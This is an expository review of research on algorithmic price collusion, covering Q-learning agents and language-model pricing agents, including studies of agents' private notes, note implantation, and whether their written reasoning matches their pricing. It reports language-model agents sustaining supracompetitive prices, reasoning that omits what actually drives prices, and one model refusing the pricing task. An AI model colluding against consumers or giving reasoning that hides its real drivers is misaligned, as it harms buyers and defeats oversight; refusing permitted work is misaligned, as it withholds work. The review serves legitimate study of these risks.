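Epivent and Lambin accept that an equilibrium strategy can punish a seller for charging too much, though it is hard to imagine a human cartel doing so. The six-price agent of Normann and colleagues is an example. It charges 1 after any mismatch in prices, so it responds to an increase to 5 exactly as it does to a cut to 3. Two such agents return to a price of 4 from any state within two periods, yet the strategy deters a patient seller from undercutting.

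A pair of agents can therefore respond to price increases and cuts alike, return to its usual prices from every state, and still punish cuts effectively. These findings remove much of the evidence for punishment but do not show that it is absent. Whether the agents deter price cuts depends on whether a cut is profitable for the agent that makes it.

### What the tables contain

Agents that had learned a general rule for cooperating should do well against a new rival that is willing to cooperate. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this with a scripted grim trigger player, which started at a high price and would keep it until the trained agent undercut it, then punish the agent permanently. Of 2,048 agents, 1,577 (77%) undercut it within four periods and never got back to cooperating.

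The agents also did badly against simpler rivals. When the rival always charged the monopoly price, the agents' prices had an average collusion index of only 0.22, or a price of about 1.57. The best one-round reply is 1.66, so on average they cut further than was profitable. These tests are demanding because a frozen agent can't find out what kind of rival it faces. They are good evidence that the agents have not learned a general rule, but weaker evidence about how they respond to the partners they trained with.

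The Q-learning agents' table is large enough to represent punishment strategies. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishment rules by hand in the same format of 225 states and 15 prices. One charges the competitive price for as long as the rival's last price is below a threshold. The other punishes permanently, using its own last price as a record that the punishment has begun. Both worked as intended against a scripted rival that cut its price for five periods.

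The agents' learned tables make economic sense only around the usual prices. The rank correlation between each agent's replies to different rival prices and the best one-round replies averaged just 0.18, and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across agents.

Their explanation is that the agents lack experience. As experimentation fades, a pair spends nearly all its time in a few states, so the entries for other states keep their starting values or reflect only a few early visits. The timing of those visits also matters. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that a collusive strategy can't be the best response to a rival that prices at random, because such a rival doesn't punish anything. In the two-price market of *Artificial Collusion*, the grim trigger becomes an equilibrium only once the probability of experimenting falls below 52%, and win-stay, lose-shift only below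 29%. Until then, the agents' experience favors the low price, and by the time punishment could work, they have fewer experiments left in which to discover it.

Agents do learn to punish in some smaller markets. Den Boer and his coauthors simulated 1,000 pairs of agents choosing between two prices. Both agents ended up playing win-stay, lose-shift in 41% of the pairs and the grim trigger in 2.4%. Another 3.6% of pairs always charged the low price, and the remaining 53% or so weren't in equilibrium. Since both agents charged the high price about 75% of the time, at least two fifths of those high-price periods came from pairs that weren't in a collusive equilibrium.

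*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also uses a simplified market that makes strategies easy to interpret. Its Q-learning agents learned to punish deviations, and the most successful ones played win-stay, lose-shift. Klein's seven-price agents also reached an exact equilibrium in most pairs. Q-learning can evidently produce real punishment, probably more often when the agents have enough experience to fill in the whole Q-table.

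### Whether cutting the price pays

In the 15-price market, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that cutting its price for one period lowered an agent's discounted profit in 946 of 1,024 pairs (92%). The average gain in the period of the cut was 0.035, and the later losses were worth 0.208. On this point they confirm the 2020 result.

That test covers only one kind of deviation, in which the agent cuts its price once and then goes back to its old strategy. To establish that neither agent can do better, an experimenter has to consider every alternative strategy. Checking them one by one is impossible, since the number of strategy pairs with 15 prices has 530 digits. Freezing one agent makes the problem manageable. Let $f(s)$ be the price that the frozen rival charges in state $s$, with $\pi$ and $\delta$ again standing for profit and the discount factor. The most that the other agent can earn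 from that state onward is

$$V(s) = \max_p \left[\pi(p, f(s)) + \delta\, V(p, f(s))\right].$$

Each of the 225 states has one such equation. Dynamic programming solves them together to find the best possible plan, given how the rival will react at every step.

The best plan raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average and by 93.7% at most. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response to their partner, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

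A longer plan can be profitable where a single price cut isn't, because it can exploit badly trained entries in the rival's table. Suppose that two agents normally earn 0.322 each per period, which is worth 6.44 at a discount factor of 0.95. The rival's table contains an entry that keeps its price at 1.97, the highest available, whenever it has just charged 1.97 and the other agent 1.66. The other agent might earn only 0.20 per period for the two periods it takes to reach that state, but it would then earn 0.427 in every later period. The plan would be worth about 8.10, or 26% more than continuing as before.

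Some of the plans that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed probably work similarly. If both agents charged 1.775 and one never reacted, the other would raise its profit by only about 10% by undercutting it forever. When the two prices are unequal, the agent that earns less can gain more from undercutting, which may account for part of the difference.

The best-response check in the 2020 paper found an average loss of only 0.2%, which is hard to reconcile with the 17.5% figure. Calvano and colleagues concluded from the check that even a very smart opponent could gain little from exploiting a trained agent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the check as changing one price at a time, after which the agent follows its own table again. If so, the two results are compatible, because gains from deviations can add up over many periods. At a discount factor of 0.95, an average improvement of less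 than 0.9% of discounted profit at each step is enough for a total gain of 17.5%.

If the 2020 check compared complete strategies, the two sets of agents must differ, possibly because of their training. Calvano and colleagues trained each pair until its strategies stopped changing. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after two million periods and restarted the market from random prices every 10,000 periods. They therefore retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule. The one-period cut was unprofitable in all five, but the best plan still gained 10.4% on average. Longer training seems to narrow the gap, but five pairs are too few to tell by how much.

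Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the agents are in a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent's expectations are correct for everything that happens in ordinary play but untested for anything else. An agent may greatly underestimate the profit from a plan that begins with two bad periods, and because it no longer experiments, it never discovers the mistake. They conclude that prices stay high because the agents never try the profitable deviations.

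Punishment may still have kept prices high while the agents were learning, even though it wouldn't deter an agent that could plan several periods ahead. Late in training, experiments are rare, and each usually consists of one unusual price followed by a return to the agent's normal strategy. This kind of deviation loses money in 92% of pairs.

Other algorithms may also learn better strategies than these. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* studies a more advanced class of algorithms in the same market. In some runs, the agents learned collusive prices much faster than Q-learning agents, and each played a best response to the other. The gaps in a Q-learning agent's table therefore don't limit what pricing algorithms in general can learn.

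### Pairing agents with strangers

If high prices come from each agent's own strategy, they should persist when the agents change partners. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso randomly matched agents from different training runs 2,000 times, with learning still off. The collusion index fell 80%, from 0.669 to 0.134, and 7.4% of the new pairs priced below the competitive level.

When the researchers matched agents whose old pairs had settled at the same price, the index was almost as low, at 0.138, so being used to different prices can't be the only cause. Two agents that each learned to stay at 1.78 would remain there if the market started there, because both tables prescribe it. But the index is an average over all 225 starting states, and from most of them the new pair evidently doesn't return to the old price. Each agent had learned to return to that price with a particular partner, and its responses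 don't work without that partner's.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, had already run this kind of test with a grid of 20 prices. Their agents earned between 70% and 87% of the possible profit gain with their training partners. With new partners and learning turned off, they returned to competitive play on average and stayed there however long the market ran. When the new partner had different costs, the agents lost 72% of their profit gain on average.

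Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the breakdown to overfitting, meaning that each agent has learned the peculiarities of its training partner instead of a strategy that works more widely. They show two pairs of agents that settled at the same high price but reacted quite differently to the same forced price cut.

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues rematched agents with learning on and experimentation off. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20% at first, so they too concluded that coordination was almost completely specific to the pair. The later result is similar, since its collusion index of 0.134 corresponds to a price of about 1.53, which would give a profit gain of about 22% if both agents charged it.

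These agents, however, could still update their tables, so their profits rose again quite quickly. They settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, at a somewhat lower profit gain than before. Turning experimentation back on restored the original level. Eschenbaum and colleagues also saw high profits return once they allowed learning, though only after many periods.

Calvano and colleagues took the quick recovery as a sign that earlier training isn't completely useless with a new partner, but comparing the recovery time with the first training time is weak evidence for this. A pair in its first training can hardly settle until it has nearly stopped experimenting, which takes about a million periods, and the rematched agents didn't have to wait for this. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the old strategies contribute nothing to the recovery, but they used frozen agents,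 so their test can't establish what a learning agent would gain from its old table.

A regulator that changed which algorithms face each other would disrupt coordination at first. If the agents kept learning in the market, they could rebuild it over tens of thousands of periods. That would take decades or more if sellers reprice daily, but a few days or less if they reprice every few seconds.

### A convention with little to communicate

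Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe what the agents have learned as a convention that the pair keeps. This behavior is stable and specific to the pair, and it could easily have been different. But most of these pairs don't meet the strict definition of a convention, because nearly every agent had a better plan available. They come much closer if the only alternatives are one-period price cuts, the kind of deviation the agents had tried.

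The pairs show even less that would count as signaling, although the agents do respond to each other's prices. When one agent is forced to change its price, the other's next price changes by far more than ordinary competition would explain.

The prices hardly vary with anything the rival doesn't already know. In 60% of the pairs, each agent charges one constant price, and in the rest the prices follow a fixed cycle. The rival charges a similar low price after a price increase as after a cut, so the other agent can't interpret the low price as a warning specifically against undercutting. At most, it could infer that the market has left its usual path, which it can already see from the previous period's prices.

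## The first language-model pricing experiments

Unlike a Q-learning agent, a language-model agent can have hidden plans. It writes notes for later use that its rival can't read, and these may include a plan to raise the price before the price moves. Researchers can read the notes, and can also rewrite them to see whether the agent's price changes. Fish and colleagues did both in a study they first released in January 2024 and were still revising in August 2026. Their main data come from GPT-4 in December 2023 and January 2024, several generations of models ago, and they repeated only part of the work on a newer model.

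### One market, two instruction texts

Before the main experiment, the researchers tested five models in a market with no rival, to rule out any that couldn't price at all. Only GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three of its runs. Two of the three runs with Anthropic's Claude 2.1 ended within six periods because the model refused to do the task. When the researchers erased GPT-4's notes after every period, it found the most profitable price in only 6 of 12 runs, compared with 12 of 12 when it kept them.

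In the main experiment, two GPT-4 agents priced against each other for 300 periods, with only their prices to communicate through. Both agents in a run received the same instructions. The researchers wrote two versions, identical except for the closing lines:

- The profit text (P1 in the paper) asks the agent to explore many pricing strategies, but adds that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability".
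- The undercutting text (P2) also asks for exploration, including risky or aggressive options, and reminds the agent that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". It tells the agent to settle on a strategy only once it is confident that the strategy is the most profitable one.

Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times and averaged the last 50 periods. Under the undercutting text, the average price was 1.689, which corresponds to a collusion index of 0.48. Each firm earned 0.286 per period, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly profits. The profit text led to clearly higher prices and profits close to the monopoly level. In some runs the price exceeded the monopoly price.

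Prices that high are hard to explain by collusion alone, because both firms would earn more if both charged less. The agents don't know the demand formula and have only 300 periods to experiment, so some probably stopped searching too early.

The undercutting text seems to have lowered prices through what it emphasizes, rather than by telling the agents something they didn't know. When the researchers asked fresh agents whether a price below the competitor's usually sells more, all 40 answers, 20 under each text, were yes. But the texts' closing lines differ in several ways, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reminder about undercutting from that of the encouragement to take risks or the advice against settling early.

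### Other conditions and a newer model

Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with one feature changed at a time:

| Change | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random swings in demand | 21 per text | Both texts lead to supracompetitive prices, the profit text to higher ones |
| One product of higher quality | 12 per text | Both firms charge supracompetitive prices; the gap between the texts is only marginally significant |
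| One agent with each text | 21 | Both prices are supracompetitive; the agent with the undercutting text earns more |
| Undercutting text, edited to prefer early profit | 12 | Average price 1.685 |
| GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4 | 21, profit text only | Average price 1.79, median 1.72 |

The runs with one agent of each kind give some evidence on whether these agents punish price cuts. The agent with the profit text charged less than it would have against a copy of itself, so it adjusted to its rival. But the rival charged even less and earned the larger profit, so any punishment it received did not outweigh the advantage of its lower price.

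The edited text states that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. If threats of future punishment keep prices high, less patient agents should charge less, but the average price barely moved from 1.689. This is weaker evidence against punishment than it seems, because the grim-trigger calculation for the standard test market shows that a firm can sustain a price of 1.685 with a discount factor of only about 0.16, and the text implies far less impatience than that. The agents were also 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars in their plans as under the original undercutting text, possibly because any mention of the future makes the model write about the future more.

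The researchers tested GPT-5.2 at its "high" reasoning setting two months after OpenAI released it in December 2025. Its average price of 1.79 gives a collusion index of 0.70. Two firms that both charged that price in every period would each earn a profit of 0.325, but these agents averaged 0.272, so prices must have varied a good deal between firms, periods or runs. GPT-5.2 still priced well above the competitive level, though the test can't show whether its prices depend on the instruction text as GPT-4's did.

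The wording of the instructions also affected bidding in auctions. Two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. Competition should push bids up to the item's full value. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments each earned an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, so the winning bid averaged about 77% of that value. Agents told instead that higher bids win more often each earned a profit of 0.6%.

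Real competitors may use quite different systems. In an April 2025 talk, Fish and colleagues reported that prices also stayed high when a language-model agent competed against a Q-learning agent. Keppo and colleagues have since examined a wider range of differences between firms.

### What the agents wrote about price wars

Fish and colleagues examined the agents' written plans to find out why the agents avoid undercutting each other. They split the plans from the 42 main runs into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that contained "price war" or "pricing war".

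An agent could mention a price war as something to start or something to avoid, so the researchers sorted the sentences by meaning. They used an OpenAI model that converts each sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers and gives sentences with similar meanings similar lists. They built one reference list from four sentences about avoiding a price war and another from four about starting one. Of the 239 sentences, 221 were closer to the reference for avoiding a price war, and about 60% of those came from agents with the profit text. The method correctly sorted all 14 sentences in a validation test, but the researchers had used eight of those to build the references.

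The agents seldom mentioned price wars, but when they did, they clearly preferred to avoid them. Two agents in 42 runs of 300 periods write 25,200 plans, and fewer than 1% of these can contain a sentence about price wars. These sentences also aren't independent observations. Each new set of notes overwrites the last, and agents are instructed to carry over whatever is important, so the same worry can reappear for many periods.

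A broader analysis sorted all 88,419 sentences into 20 groups by meaning. Plans to keep undercutting the competitor were most typical of the undercutting text, and plans to hold the price within a profitable range were most typical of the profit text. This fits the difference in prices but doesn't show that the plans caused it, since the instructions could have affected the plans and the prices separately.

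### Rewriting an agent's notes

To test for a causal link, Fish and colleagues developed a method they call implantation. A simulation, unlike a real market, can go back to an earlier point and continue under changed conditions. The test has four steps:

1. Return a finished run to the start of one of periods 2 to 13.
2. Replace one agent's plans with a single sentence, such as a warning to avoid large price drops because they could start a price war.
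3. Erase the agent's other notes, its "insights", in case they contradict the new plan.
4. Let the agent choose a price, and compare it with the price it chose in the original run.

The test used three warnings, 42 runs, two agents and 12 periods, which gave 3,024 comparisons. The warnings raised the price by 0.039 on average. Fish and colleagues put this at about 5% of the monopoly markup, the gap between the monopoly price and unit cost. It equals a rise of about 0.09 on the collusion index. In a second test, they implanted four sentences about undercutting, and the price fell by 0.038.

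The erased notes complicate the result. The original agent had a full set of notes and the altered agent had one sentence, so some of the change may come from what the researchers removed. They acknowledge this, and point out that the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions. Comparing the two tests directly removes most of the problem, because both erased the same notes at the same points in the same runs:

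| Instruction text | Change after a warning | Change after an undercutting plan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | +0.020 | −0.050 | 0.070 |
| Undercutting | +0.058 | −0.025 | 0.083 |
| Both | +0.039 | −0.038 | 0.077 |

The difference of 0.077 must come from the implanted sentences. This is good evidence that what an agent reads in its notes moves its next price in the expected direction.

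It is less certain how much a warning raises the price by itself, because neither test included agents with blank notes or a neutral sentence. If the two kinds of sentence are equally strong, erasing the notes lowered the price by about 0.015 under the profit text and raised it by about the same amount under the undercutting text. That would make sense if the old notes had favored high prices in the first case and low prices in the second. Fish and colleagues interpret the same pattern as evidence that agents with the profit text are already predisposed to avoid price wars, even when their plans don't mention them, so a warning has less effect.

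The test also covers only the start of a run, when the agent has at most 12 periods of history to consult and its notes probably matter most. It measures one price, so it can't show whether a warning would still affect prices 200 periods later.

### Responses to the rival's last price

The warnings suggest that agents expect retaliation. To see whether they actually retaliate, Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depends on the two prices of the previous period:

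$$p_t = c + \kappa\, p_{t-1} + \lambda\, r_{t-1} + \text{error}$$

Here $p$ is the agent's price and $r$ is its rival's. The constant $c$ differs for each firm in each run, which removes lasting differences in price level. The analysis covers periods 101 to 300, when every agent has a full 100 periods of history.

The effect of the rival's last price, $\lambda$, was 0.103 under the profit text and 0.022 under the undercutting text, where it was only marginally significant. If a rival cuts its price by ten cents, an agent with the profit text lowers its own by about one cent in the next period. The effect of the agent's own last price, $\kappa$, was 0.484 and 0.280 respectively, so a response fades over several periods. Fish and colleagues conclude that this is consistent with a reward-punishment scheme, and that the scheme is steeper under the profit text, which leads to higher prices.

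The response has the right sign for punishment, but it is too small. A best one-round reply would be several times as large. The average response also wouldn't deter a price cut. Suppose that both firms charge the monopoly price and one cuts to 1.66 for a single period, gaining 0.074. The rival lowers its price by 0.027 in the next period and by about half as much in each period after that. This costs the firm that cut its price about 0.026 in total, only a third of its gain. Agents may react more sharply to a large cut than to the ordinary price movements that dominate the data, but the regression can't show this.

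Several other kinds of behavior would also produce a positive response. The agent might copy its rival, or both prices might drift in the same direction as the agents separately learn about demand. Even plain undercutting would do it. A sample history in the paper's appendix, from an agent with slightly different instructions, illustrates the problem:

| Period | Agent's price | Rival's price | Agent's profit |
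|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 0.248 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 1.90 | 0.313 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 0.334 |
| 9 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0.327 |

From period 7 on, the agent charges exactly five cents less than its rival's price in the previous period. A regression on these prices would show a strong response to the rival, even though such undercutting is ordinary competition. The agent's profit also rises with its first two cuts, so an agent that looked only at its own profit might have made them too.

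An impulse-response test, like the one Calvano and colleagues ran on Q-learning agents, would help separate these explanations. The researchers' published tests of language-model agents change an agent's notes but not its rival's price. Later experiments hide the rival's prices, which is another way to test whether agents rely on watching each other.

An agent can fear a price war without having sent or received a message. Implantation provides good evidence that an agent's price varies with its private plans, as a signal must. The only evidence that the rival responds comes from the regression, which estimates that a rival would raise its price by about 0.004 in response to a rise of 0.039. That is less than the one-cent step in which the agents see prices. The experiment did not test whether the rival would react to a change in just one feature of the price, such as a digit. Later work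 on focal prices and price leadership looks more closely at what agents infer from each other's prices.

### Whether the written reasons can be trusted

Much of this evidence depends on an agent's notes containing some truth about how it sets prices. In their 2025 talk, Fish and colleagues said they used the notes because outside researchers can't examine the internal workings of the leading commercial models, so they have to combine what a model does with the reasons it gives. In their paper, they acknowledge research showing that such reasons can mislead, and respond that they checked the notes against behavior through implantation. They also avoided asking the models to describe their own strategies, because Manning, Zhu and Horton had found those descriptions unreliable.

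Implanting rewritten notes changed the agents' prices, so the notes do influence pricing. But this tests how an agent uses notes that someone else wrote. An agent could follow such notes faithfully and still leave its real reasons out of its own. Fish and colleagues' idea that the agents have an unwritten predisposition to avoid price wars implies that their notes omit a reason of this kind.

The sample history shows a smaller mismatch between an agent's plan and its prices. By period 10, the agent planned to "continue" pricing 25 to 50 cents below its competitor. In the last four periods, it had never charged less than its competitor. It had undercut the competitor's previous price, which roughly fits the plan, but by only five or ten cents.

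Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested whether agents' stated reasoning matched their behavior, using nine models in the standard test market with two firms and with three. For each agent in the two-firm market, they drew a diagram of the causes it mentioned in its reasoning, such as "the competitor's price affects my price". They drew a second diagram from its behavior, using statistical tests of whether past values of one quantity help to predict another. They measured how faithful the reasoning was by how much the two diagrams overlapped. Separately, they compared how cooperative or competitive each agent claimed to be with how it priced.

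The faithfulness of a model's written reasoning was largely unrelated to how high its prices were. The most collusive model's reasoning accurately reflected its cooperative intentions but poorly reflected what its prices depended on. GPT-5 had the most faithful reasoning in the three-firm market and charged supracompetitive prices in both markets. Lee and Park conclude that a regulator can't rely on monitoring written reasoning alone.

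The researchers' measure of behavior has the same weakness as the regression in the earlier study. If copies of one model set the prices, their shared training is a hidden common cause. The researchers consider such causes unlikely because the simulation records everything an agent sees, but it doesn't record the training. The three-firm measure is also easy to satisfy because it counts a link whenever one firm mentions another in more than about 2% of periods, and only six links are possible. GPT-5's perfect score could simply mean that every firm occasionally mentioned both rivals and that all the prices moved together.

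### Replications

Garra independently repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, using the same two texts and 21 runs of each. The profit text again led to higher prices and profits, and the difference was highly significant.

The results did not support the claim that both texts lead to supracompetitive prices. Under the profit text, 16 of the 21 runs ended above the competitive price and only one ended above the monopoly price. Under the undercutting text, only 6 ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below it. In the seven runs of each text without rescaled prices, the average was 1.730 under the profit text and 1.398 under the undercutting text. At 1.398, either firm could earn more by raising its price alone, so these agents were pricing too low, the opposite mistake from that of the GPT-4 agents that priced above the monopoly level.

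Garra also found 1,610 sentences that mentioned price wars, nearly seven times as many as in the GPT-4 runs. The shares he reports imply that about 54% were closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one, compared with 92% for GPT-4. He used a different model to sort the sentences, and warns that many in the "starting" group only discuss how to respond aggressively. In both studies, though, most of the sentences about avoiding a price war came from the profit text.

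The regressions give conflicting results about which text makes agents more responsive. The last column below shows $\lambda/(1-\kappa)$, the eventual change in an agent's price after a permanent one-unit change in its rival's price.

| Model and text | Own last price ($\kappa$) | Rival's last price ($\lambda$) | Eventual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, profit | 0.484 | 0.103 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4, undercutting | 0.280 | 0.022 | 0.03 |
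| DeepSeek-V3.1, profit | 0.919 | 0.077 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, undercutting | 0.829 | 0.165 | 0.96 |

With DeepSeek-V3.1, the agents that charged less responded more to their rivals. Garra suspected that prices had settled too early for the later periods to be informative, so he also looked at periods 2 to 150. The responses were much larger, at 0.329 and 0.526, but the order was the same. This goes against the idea that a steeper punishment scheme explains the higher prices under the profit text. The estimates of the eventual responses are imprecise but close to 1, which suggests that DeepSeek agents end up roughly matching their rivals, and matching can keep prices low as easily as high.

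Other models also charge high prices to varying degrees. Fish and colleagues report that they found this in follow-up work on several models, including some from Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini series. All three proprietary models that Lee and Park tested kept prices above the competitive level even with three firms. In a related study, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell instead of setting prices, and they divided the market between them. Because it tested a different kind of competition, the study isn't a replication of the pricing result.

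The best causal evidence that an agent's notes affect its prices still comes from one research group's work with GPT-4. Garra could not afford the extra simulations that implantation requires, and the GPT-5.2 runs measured only prices and profits.

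## Focal prices, price leadership and digits among language-model agents

An agent's private notes can change its price, but this doesn't show whether its rival infers anything from that price. Later experiments suggest several conventions that language-model agents might share, such as following a steady high price, stopping at a price ceiling or leaving each product to one firm. Any of these could benefit both firms without being a signal, since a rival may be responding only to the price's effect on profits.

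### Where patient agents settle

Keppo and colleagues ran their main experiments in the standard test market with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a freely downloadable model with about 32 billion parameters. The agents see much the same history as those of Fish and colleagues, and they also keep written plans from one period to the next. The prompt states a discount factor, which is 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for one that should care only about current profit. A run ends when the two prices have stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods in a row, or after 1,000 periods. The researchers made 10 runs of each pairing:

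| Pairing | Average price | Collusion index | Periods until the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.801 | 0.73 | 195 |
| Two impatient agents | 1.472 | 0.00 | 159 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.619 | 0.32 | 141 |
| Patient 32-billion and 14-billion models | 1.775 | 0.67 | 458 |
| Patient agent and frozen Q-learning agent | 1.506 | 0.07 | 1,000 |
| Patient agent and adaptive Q-learning agent | 1.583 | 0.24 | 1,000 |

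Two patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive price, and two impatient ones charged almost exactly the competitive price. Only the discount factor differed between these conditions, so the instructions affected prices in the direction that repeated-game theory predicts.

It is less clear how the patient agents arrived at 1.80. Under the demand formula, 1.80 is also about the best price for a monopolist selling one product, and a single agent with the market to itself settled at 1.82. Two agents might therefore choose the same price without coordinating. This can't be the whole explanation, because an agent facing a rival at 1.80 could raise its current profit by 11% by charging 1.61. Something must also keep the agent from finding that lower price or from switching to it.

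With three patient agents, the average price rose to 2.00. A lone seller's best price can't explain this increase because it doesn't depend on the number of rivals. But 2.00 is both a round number and exactly the monopoly price for three firms in this market. Rescaling all amounts of money, as Fish and colleagues did in some of their runs, could separate these two explanations. If amounts were multiplied by 3.1, for example, agents that had found the monopoly price would charge 6.20, while agents that favor round numbers might charge 6.00 or 6.50.

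The larger markets also looked more competitive than they were, because Keppo and colleagues compared every price with the competitive price for two firms. With five agents, the lowest price in the final period averaged 1.514, which they report as 3% above the competitive level. The competitive price for five firms is about 1.31, so the agents' lowest price was actually about 15% above it.

A second model, GPT-5-mini, responded much more strongly to the instructions. In five runs, two patient agents averaged 2.31, far above the monopoly price. At that price each firm earns only about 7% more than it would by competing, so the agents were not coordinating well to raise profits. Two impatient agents averaged 1.05, barely above unit cost. When the researchers told two patient agents to avoid collusion, their average price fell to 1.04. Prices this far from both the competitive and monopoly levels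 suggest that the model was reacting more to the wording than to what it had learned about the market.

### A larger model and a smaller one

Keppo and colleagues also paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version. Both agents were patient, and prices ended 21% above the competitive level, almost as high as with two large models. The researchers conclude that the larger model became the leader and the smaller one the follower.

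The evidence for these roles comes from one representative run. During the first 344 periods, the larger model charged 1.82 on average and changed its price 48 times, while the smaller model averaged 1.89 and made 83 changes. In period 21, the smaller model wrote that it was matching its rival's price of 1.85. It later settled between 1.80 and 1.85. The larger model then moved to 1.75, writing that it could win more customers this way without starting a price war.

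The leader ended up undercutting the follower, so this isn't leadership in the usual sense. If the larger model charges 1.75 and the smaller one 1.80, the demand formula gives them profits of 0.343 and 0.300. If both charged 1.80, each would earn 0.327. The smaller model apparently didn't retaliate against a price cut that reduced its profit by about 8%, which doesn't look like a reward-punishment scheme. It might have accepted a small loss to avoid a price war, or it might not have detected that the cut was reducing its profit.

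The pair's prices also took more than twice as long to converge as those of two large models. If the difference in size had made coordination easier by giving them clear roles, we would expect their prices to converge sooner. Perhaps the smaller model learned more slowly. Keppo and colleagues didn't report a pairing of two small models, which would help separate the effect of unequal size from that of using a weaker model.

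A steady high price can also raise a rival's price through ordinary competition. In a representative run with one patient and one impatient agent, the patient agent stayed at about 1.65 and the impatient one at about 1.60. An agent that cares only about current profit would respond to 1.65 by charging about 1.55, which is well above the competitive price. More than half of the impatient agent's markup over the competitive price can therefore be explained without any convention.

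The smaller model's comment about matching 1.85 is some evidence that it responded to its rival's price. To show that the price worked as a signal, researchers would have to change it in the record and see whether the smaller model's price moved with it more than ordinary competition would explain. They could also replace the larger model with a program that always charges 1.82. If the smaller model still settled between 1.80 and 1.85, a steady price would have been all the guidance it needed.

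### Language models paired with Q-learning agents

Keppo and colleagues trained Q-learning agents in pairs until their strategies stopped changing, then matched one of them with a patient language-model agent. They froze the Q-learning agent's table in some runs and let the agent keep learning in others. Prices never stayed close enough to end a run early. The lowest price in period 1,000 averaged 2% above the competitive price with frozen agents and 8% above with adaptive ones.

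The researchers attribute this to incompatible signals. In one run, the language-model agent kept its price at 1.59 and wrote that it hoped to encourage cooperation. The Q-learning agent kept jumping between prices, and the language-model agent eventually cut its price to match a rival price of 1.51. In the terms of Lowe and colleagues, the steady price looks like positive signaling without positive listening, because it reflected a plan but had no visible effect on the rival.

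However, Q-learning agents also fail to coordinate with unfamiliar agents of their own kind. In the rematching test by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, frozen agents had an average collusion index of 0.134 with new partners, between the 0.07 and 0.24 of these mixed pairs. The Q-learning agents in the mixed pairs may therefore have failed because their partner was new, regardless of its type.

The adaptive agents' training could also be responsible. Keppo and colleagues give a decay rate of 0.004 for random experiments, a thousand times the rate Calvano and colleagues used. At that rate, an agent makes only about 250 random choices before experimentation effectively ends. If the original training used this rate, much of each agent's table would have stayed close to its starting values. If the schedule restarted when an adaptive agent met the language model, that agent would have priced at random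 in about a quarter of the 1,000 periods. Either would make it hard for a partner to find a pattern in the agent's prices.

The measures also make these pairs look less successful. Keppo and colleagues use the lowest price in the final period for pairs that never settled, but an average price for those that did. The rule for ending a run would also count some successful pairs of Q-learning agents as failures, because such pairs often end at two different prices or in a cycle. 1,000 periods is very short for an adaptive agent, since the rematched pairs in earlier work needed tens of thousands to recover.

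The failure doesn't always occur, since Fish and colleagues found high prices in the same kind of pairing. A good comparison would pair a frozen Q-learning agent with another Q-learning agent it had never played, under the same rules and for the same 1,000 periods. If that pair did no better, there would be little reason to attribute the failure to the difference between the two kinds of agent.

### High prices as anchors

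Bichler and colleagues studied how the set-up around a language model affects its pricing. They built most of their agents on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and varied what the model reads and how it answers:

| Label | Model's answer | History it reads | Periods between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-R-1 (raw-history agent) | One price | Each of the last 100 periods | 1 |
| P-S-1 | One price | Summary of the last 100 periods | 1 |
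| D-S-1 (summary agent) | Probabilities for 21 prices | Summary of the last 100 periods | 1 |
| D-S-25 (summary agent) | Probabilities for 21 prices | Summary of the last 75 periods | 25 |
| D-S-50 (summary agent) | Probabilities for 21 prices | Summary of the last 150 periods | 50 |

The summaries list each price the agent has tried, how often it tried it, and the average sales and profit that followed.

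Many of these experiments use a harsher market than the standard one. The products are identical, and the firm with the lowest price sells all 1,000 units, or splits them equally with any firm that ties. Each unit costs the firm 0.10, and customers pay up to 0.36. When two firms choose from a grid of 21 prices, competition should leave prices between 0.100 and 0.126.

In one run, the raw-history agent faced a simple program that raises its price by one step after making a sale and lowers it by one step after making none. From period 3, the agent charged the same price as the program. Each tie counted as a sale, so the program moved up a step and the agent moved up with it. They reached the ceiling of 0.36 in period 21 and stayed there for the rest of the 100-period run. Since both sides set their prices at the same time, the agent must have predicted the program's next step.

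The agent adapted quickly, but its price was not a signal, because the program reacted only to its own sales and would have taken the same upward step if the agent had charged any higher price. Matching the program at the ceiling earned the agent 130 per period, but this wasn't its best plan. It could have charged one step less, taken the whole market and earned 247. The program would then have dropped one step, and a tie at that lower price would have earned the agent 123.5 and sent the program back to the ceiling. Alternating between these two moves would have earned the agent an average of about 185 per period, over 40% more than matching.

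Other opponents exploited the agent's high prices or ignored them. A learning algorithm called coin betting, which uses the rival's price to calculate what every possible price would have earned, priced one or two steps below the agent and took 71% of the two firms' combined profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods the agent stopped pricing high, and both prices fell. Against another algorithm that makes the same kind of calculation, the agent jumped to the price ceiling and stayed there for 45 periods, but its rival did not follow. Bichler and colleagues ran each pairing only once, but the results show that a high price can't coordinate a market unless the rival has a reason to follow it.

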